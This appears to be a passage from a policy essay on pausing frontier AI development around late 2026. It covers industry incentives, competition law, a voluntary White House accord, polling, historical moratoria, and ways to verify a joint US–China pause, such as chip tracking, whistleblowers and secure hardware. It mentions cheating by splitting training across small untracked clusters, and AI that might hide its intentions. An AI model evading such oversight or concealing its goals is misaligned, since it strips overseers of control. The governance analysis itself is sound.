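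The companies that supply AI developers have more to lose from a joint slowdown. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, investors feared tighter limits on data centres. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep* reports that Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% in a day and those of AMD, another chipmaker, fell 17.3%. These falls suggest investors expect a broad, lasting slowdown to cost these companies far more than the short stops of 2026 did.

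Developers may also need government permission to stop together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a slowdown like this would be legal, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination need government support. Two companies that wanted to pause together might therefore have to keep developing AI until a government acted.

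### What governments have done

President Trump, who has repeatedly said "Whoever wins AI, wins," has mostly sided with the developers that want to continue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its measures include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Amodei welcomes it because it recommends steps similar to admitting outside evaluators, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

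A voluntary accord still gives the government more than it had before the summer's incidents, and an auditor could later check whether a company was keeping a promise to pause. But a company that refused to stop at the last stage would break no law. Amodei thinks only legislation can make every company comply. His proposed law would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

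OpenAI's proposal is similar in that it calls for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with people's ability to monitor what a model is doing. It also calls for a limit, which society could raise over time, on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But according to UA.News, the proposal doesn't specify what governments should do or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

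Some members of Congress want to go further. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against the dangers of AI, but it hasn't become law. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development urgently and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

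The midterms make legislation more likely, but a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Even strict limits on data centres might do little at first. Praveen Agrawal, a banking executive interviewed by NDTV, expects the centres already under construction to support new models through 2028. AI could fully automate software engineering before that capacity runs out, according to the AI Futures Project's median forecasts. To slow AI in time, a law would probably have to restrict how developers use the chips they already have.

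By early December 2026, the US government had not ordered a developer to stop training a frontier model or passed a law that would let it do so at an agreed threshold. So almost all the evidence that people would stop at the last stage comes from companies acting alone, for short periods they chose.

### Public opinion and jobs

Americans are much less divided about the pace of AI than their leaders are. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly. The concern crosses party lines, and about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

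The answers also suggest that the China argument persuades fewer people than Trump might hope. About half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want only a few safety tests, not a stop to development. Other surveys come closer to measuring support for a stop. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found support in both parties for stricter regulation. None of these results show how much voters would give up for a pause, for example by forgoing cheaper services or a rise in their savings.

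Public opinion affects policy more when voters care enough about an issue to let it decide their vote. Few Americans in the September survey thought one party would handle AI better than the other, which makes it hard for them to vote for a slowdown. Data centres became a prominent issue in several major races, but people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills. The Democratic victory therefore isn't clear evidence that voters wanted to slow AI.

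The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually shape regulation over many years, mostly behind closed doors, and lose influence as an issue becomes more important politically. If he is right, Dickens may overestimate how well AI companies will be able to lobby near human level, because AI will probably be a far more prominent issue by then.

Dickens himself raises the counterpoint that people will turn strongly against AI when it takes their jobs. Fear of job losses is widespread. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and people in the September survey were about as likely to want the government to protect the workforce as to want it to keep AI under control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway.

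These surveys measure fear of losing work, and Theusch still had his job, so this evidence doesn't show whether people who lose work to AI become more willing to support a pause. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they lost their jobs, or compare places where AI had replaced many workers with similar places where it hadn't.

Even a strong reaction to job losses might not produce a pause on the most dangerous work. A government could respond to angry truck drivers by banning driverless trucks or paying for retraining, while developers continued to automate AI research. Protecting jobs would also delay dangerous AI only if the government restricted the general models used both to replace workers and to automate AI research.

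Political pressure from job losses could also come too late. Developers can use a new model for their own research before they sell it to anyone, and other employers need time to reorganise work around it. AI could therefore take over much of AI research before it replaced most truck drivers or office workers. The largest job losses would then come after the last stage at which a pause was meant to begin.

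## Whether restraint now makes later restraint easier

Support for a late pause may depend on whether anyone has tried to slow AI before. Voters and governments may accept only a limited amount of restraint, in which case an early pause would leave less support for a late one. Or restraint may get easier with practice, because officials learn how to carry it out and the public sees that it can be done.

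### Credit and practice

Two of Bostrom's warnings in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fit the first view. He says that a premature pause may make people less willing to support another, and that unheeded calls for a pause may discredit the people who made them. The first warning is plausible partly because voters would see nothing happen whether the pause had prevented a catastrophe or been unnecessary.

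Grace expects restraint now to make later restraint easier, because a first pause would show doubters that a second is possible. Governments would also keep some of the staff, laws and foreign contacts from the first attempt.

Both could be right about the same pause, since it might use up public patience and still leave trained inspectors behind. Bostrom's scenario with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50% can be used to estimate roughly how much these effects matter. In that scenario, a late pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk at launch from 38.7% to 20.2%. Suppose the late pause has a 50% chance of happening, and a one-year early pause carries over in full, cutting the risk by a twentieth. The early pause would increase the expected risk if it lowered the chance of the late one from 50% to less than about 42%. If it raised that chance to 60%, the expected risk would fall from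 29.5% to 26.2%, and over half of the reduction would come from the late pause being more likely. The political after-effects of a short early pause could therefore matter as much as the delay itself.

### Earlier moratoria

Biologists have paused their own work several times. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they did so for about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and kept a standing committee to advise on them.

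NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. Many biologists came to think they had been too cautious, which makes Asilomar a good test of Bostrom's first warning. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, soon regretted it. But at least some of Asilomar's organisers were willing to try a pause again. In 2015, Berg and David Baltimore joined a call to hold off on editing human genes in ways that children would inherit.

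In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the United States stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials exempted some projects, and the halt lasted until December 2017, when a federal review process replaced it. That process examined only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this type, pending new rules. The first pause did not prevent a second, but the second owed a lot to arguments about the origin of COVID-19.

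The nuclear powers' early attempt to stop testing was more discouraging. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted all nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. No treaty or inspectors backed the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, followed two weeks later by the United States. Yet in August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

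The 2023 open letter asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so, so the letter is a test of Bostrom's second warning, about calls that go unheeded. No AI catastrophe occurred over the next three years, but people who wanted to slow AI gained influence. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slower pace. The letter may have helped by making the idea familiar, but more capable models and the attack on Hugging Face probably contributed much more.

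| Attempt | What stopped | For how long | What remained | Later restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | All tests by three countries | Almost 3 years | Test-ban negotiations | A partial ban in 1963, then further treaties |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Some types of experiment | About 7 months | NIH guidelines and an advisory committee | A similar appeal on gene editing in 2015 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New US federal funding for some virus research | Just over 3 years | A federal review process | Another funding halt in 2025 |
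| AI open letter, 2023 | Nothing | No halt | No new institution | Short company pauses in 2026 |

None of these attempts prevented later restraint, which mildly supports Grace's view. But four cases are very few, and new scares helped bring about much of the later restraint, as when the Cuban missile crisis came between the collapse of the nuclear halt and the 1963 treaty. These attempts also required smaller sacrifices than an AI pause would. The biologists gave up a narrow set of experiments, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons and could still test underground. An AI pause would interrupt the main business of some very valuable companies, so it could use up more goodwill.

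### When a temporary pause doesn't end

Matthew Barnett worries about the opposite, that a first pause could make restraint too easy to continue. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he distinguishes moratoria that governments or scientists soon lift, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from those that become lasting bans, such as the bans on human cloning. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

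A temporary pause could be extended indefinitely. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed several nuclear power plants, supposedly for three months, but the closures became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether. A government could also set conditions for lifting a pause that nobody can meet. Barnett doubted that developers could prove within decades that an AI wasn't hiding its intentions. The longer a pause lasted, the more people might fear sudden progress after it ended, which would be another reason not to lift it.

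Bostrom adds that people might keep postponing the restart without ever deciding to abandon AI. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but thinks "not today" each time. Rivalry would probably force a decision if several developers were ready to launch, but a single international body could go on postponing. He also expects a pause designed by officials for practical reasons to be easier to end than one that comes from a mass movement against AI.

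Barnett's other main objection, that a long pause would be hard to sustain, is in tension with this worry. He argues that any country that broke the pause could become extremely rich, much as tax havens profit from undercutting other countries, but on a much larger scale. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive might delay AI by only a decade. He concludes that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. If he's right, a permanent pause is unlikely to happen by accident. Barnett can still reply that governments might do lasting damage to freedom while trying to maintain one.

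The German closures had an end date, but it didn't hold. A better safeguard against extending a pause might be to state in advance what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence. For groups such as MIRI, which want a halt that could last decades, an extension wouldn't necessarily be a failure.

### What a joint late pause would need

If the United States and China stopped together near human level, each would want to know that the other really had. MIRI says in its plain-language summary of verification methods that governments need to know where AI chips are, how people are using them, and what the resulting models can do.

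The first requirement is a record of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because relatively few companies make the chips and developers can link many small sites to train one model. Under MIRI's draft treaty, each country would start tracking its computing infrastructure before the agreement took effect. Officials and international staff would then go to the biggest data centres first to prevent chip smuggling. Scher and colleagues expect this to secure most of the chips quickly, since relatively few facilities hold them.

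Small sites would still be a problem. In a 2026 paper, MIRI's Robi Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed the highest current regulatory threshold, 10²⁶ operations, with less than $4 billion of hardware divided among clusters too small for regulators to track. This would be expensive but possible for a government determined to cheat, so inspectors would need other ways to catch it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten such methods by what they require. Governments can use some, such as satellite images, with little or no help from the country they suspect. Others need that country's permission, and the rest need rules about the design of advanced hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent checks on large data centres:

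- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The last three need no new technology, and training a leading model has usually involved enough people to make secrecy difficult. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If a violation involved that many people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed. The simplest checks could then weaken just as a late pause begins. AI might also help with inspections by then, since inspectors could wipe an AI auditor's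 memory after it had seen confidential material. Both countries would have to trust the auditor, however.

An agreed trigger needs its own technical work, because someone has to choose a limit and justify it before inspectors can enforce it. Inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, or that a model scored below a set level on a test. Baker and colleagues point out that neither result shows whether the limit prevents the danger.

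Governments also need the legal power to stop a training run, and no US law provides it at an agreed threshold. State laws have begun to require reporting instead. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). These laws help auditors and whistleblowers, but they don't let a state halt training.

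The two governments also need a reliable way to talk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that at first only Beijing announced the new US–China dialogue on AI. The United States announced it in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither government has a mature institution for these talks. According to Asia Society, China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and the evaluation process that Trump ordered in June is voluntary, incomplete and focused on cybersecurity. Officials can talk before they solve this, but they can't easily agree on a trigger if neither side knows who would measure it.

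### How long verification takes to build

Estimates of how long verification would take to be ready range from no time to most of a decade, mainly because they concern different methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say governments can't yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate facility that both sides have checked, where they can examine sensitive data without exposing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) allows up to four years of research on the hardware methods it ranks highest, then another four to get them into widespread use.

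| Method | Estimated time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Can begin at once if inspectors have access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Recognising training from power use and similar signs | Under 2 years, then months to years to make the equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
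| Adding secure processors to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including time to replace old chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
| Highest-priority hardware methods | 5.5–8 years in all | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

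If work on the last row began in January 2027, the hardware would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* forecasts that the countries that now dominate chip manufacturing will lose much of their leverage between about 2032 and 2036, so the work could finish too late to be useful. If the AI Futures Project's median forecasts are right and AI automates software engineering between 2027 and 2030, the work would almost certainly finish too late for a pause before that point.

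Researchers have made progress since these estimates began to appear. In 2026, MIRI published papers describing a classifier that recognises training from a chip's memory and power use, and demonstrating that inspectors can reproduce an AI model's output exactly, even on different hardware. Reproducing the output would let inspectors check whether a data centre ran the model it claimed to run. But neither result is a finished inspection system, and Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no work. The exceptions they mention were grants of $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025, which together equal at most about two hours of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Reuters reported for July 2026.

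AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't have to wait for any of this hardware. Inspectors could work inside AI companies and watch employees work. They could probably check compliance with detailed rules this way, such as a ban on AI doing AI research by itself. Inspectors from each country would see the secrets of the other's companies, although AI Frontiers thinks this may not be much worse than the leaks that already happen.

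Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often replace advanced technology. They suggest that inspectors who see sensitive code might live on site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets are out of date. Verification could therefore be fast if governments accept very intrusive inspections, but will take years if they insist on keeping almost everything confidential. A frightened government might accept much more intrusion than it would today. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks as evidence that severe threats can lead rivals to cooperate fairly quickly.

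### Preparing now and pausing later

People who want to prepare now and pause later think governments can get much of the benefit of practice without using up any political support. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments can prepare to regulate AI without having to decide now whether to regulate it. Part of its case is that precaution gives little guidance on what to restrict while the risks are so uncertain. A register of chips or a team of trained inspectors could be useful under many different rules.

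The argument for starting now is that the means of restraint may disappear. In the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) says nobody may be able to tell when governments have passed the point of no return. Chips could spread too widely to track, better algorithms could make smaller clusters dangerous, or someone could release a model able to automate AI research. He recommends tracking chips, developing verification and sharing information with China, and thinks this would cost relatively little today.

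Preparation would also let governments wait for better evidence. If it cut the time needed to arrange a halt from two years to six months, governments that might want a halt to start in two years could watch AI for another 18 months before deciding, instead of having to decide now.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint could concentrate power, lose ground to authoritarian governments and provoke a backlash, but still concludes that people should try hard to get into a position where they can restrain AI when necessary. This seems reasonable, since a government that has prepared for a pause can still decide against one.

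In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to set the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes this as a request for tools, whereas the 2023 letter demanded an immediate stop. A developer or official could support the tools without agreeing on when to use them. The Institute for Progress wants the US–China dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

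Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects less from the dialogue. It thinks the most important decisions will be made inside each country, and that the two governments can reduce risks separately because doing so protects their own security. Acting separately, they could build much of what a pause needs, including chip records and better security, but they probably couldn't pause, because each would worry that the other was still training.

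The main weakness of the middle position is that the later pause may never happen. Like Bostrom's swimmer, leaders could put off starting a pause as easily as ending one, saying at each stage that the tools need more work or that the next model will be more informative. A trigger agreed in advance makes this harder, but Anthropic dropped its own advance commitment to pause when competition became fiercer. A trigger set by law or treaty would be harder to drop than a company policy, so it would add much more to the middle position than further voluntary commitments.

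Governments may not prepare in time either. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that there won't be several years to set up an expert bureaucracy, and that a US president will make critical decisions quickly, with whatever plans and staff already exist. This makes preparation more valuable, because even a half-finished inspection plan could shape what the president chooses. It also suggests that people who rely on careful preparation are assuming more foresight than governments usually show.

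### Whether preparation needs a slowdown

Governments could do much of the preparation without slowing AI development. They could register chips, protect whistleblowers, give regulators legal powers and train inspectors. Outside evaluators have already examined internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives both sides practice at managing access and protecting secrets. But the companies invited these evaluators and still control what they see, whereas a treaty inspector would need access even when a company objected.

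A slowdown would mainly help with work that takes years. Suppose the dangerous stage is two years away at the present pace. Adding secure processors to existing chips is estimated to take one to three years, so engineers might not finish in time. If governments halved the pace of AI development, engineers would have four years, which covers that whole estimate and most of the estimated range for new chips. The highest-priority hardware methods would still not be ready in time. These benefits assume that developers don't make up the lost time near the end.

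A modest slowdown is therefore most useful if governments won't accept intrusive inspections but would accept a few years of work on better hardware. If they would let inspectors into AI companies now, they don't need to slow AI to get ready. If they insist on the most ambitious hardware, slowing AI by half won't give them enough time.

A full test of the system for pausing AI training requires at least a short pause, in which companies shut down their training runs, inspectors confirm it, and officials decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the checks before governments rely on them. Two countries could begin with a few data centres each, stop training there for a week, and let one team try to hide a run from the other.

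This would cost far less than a general pause, and it would show whether inspectors can tell an idle training cluster from a busy one. The company pauses of 2026 could have served the same purpose. OpenAI took about three weeks to disclose that its September pause had ended, but treaty inspectors would need to detect a restart while it was happening.
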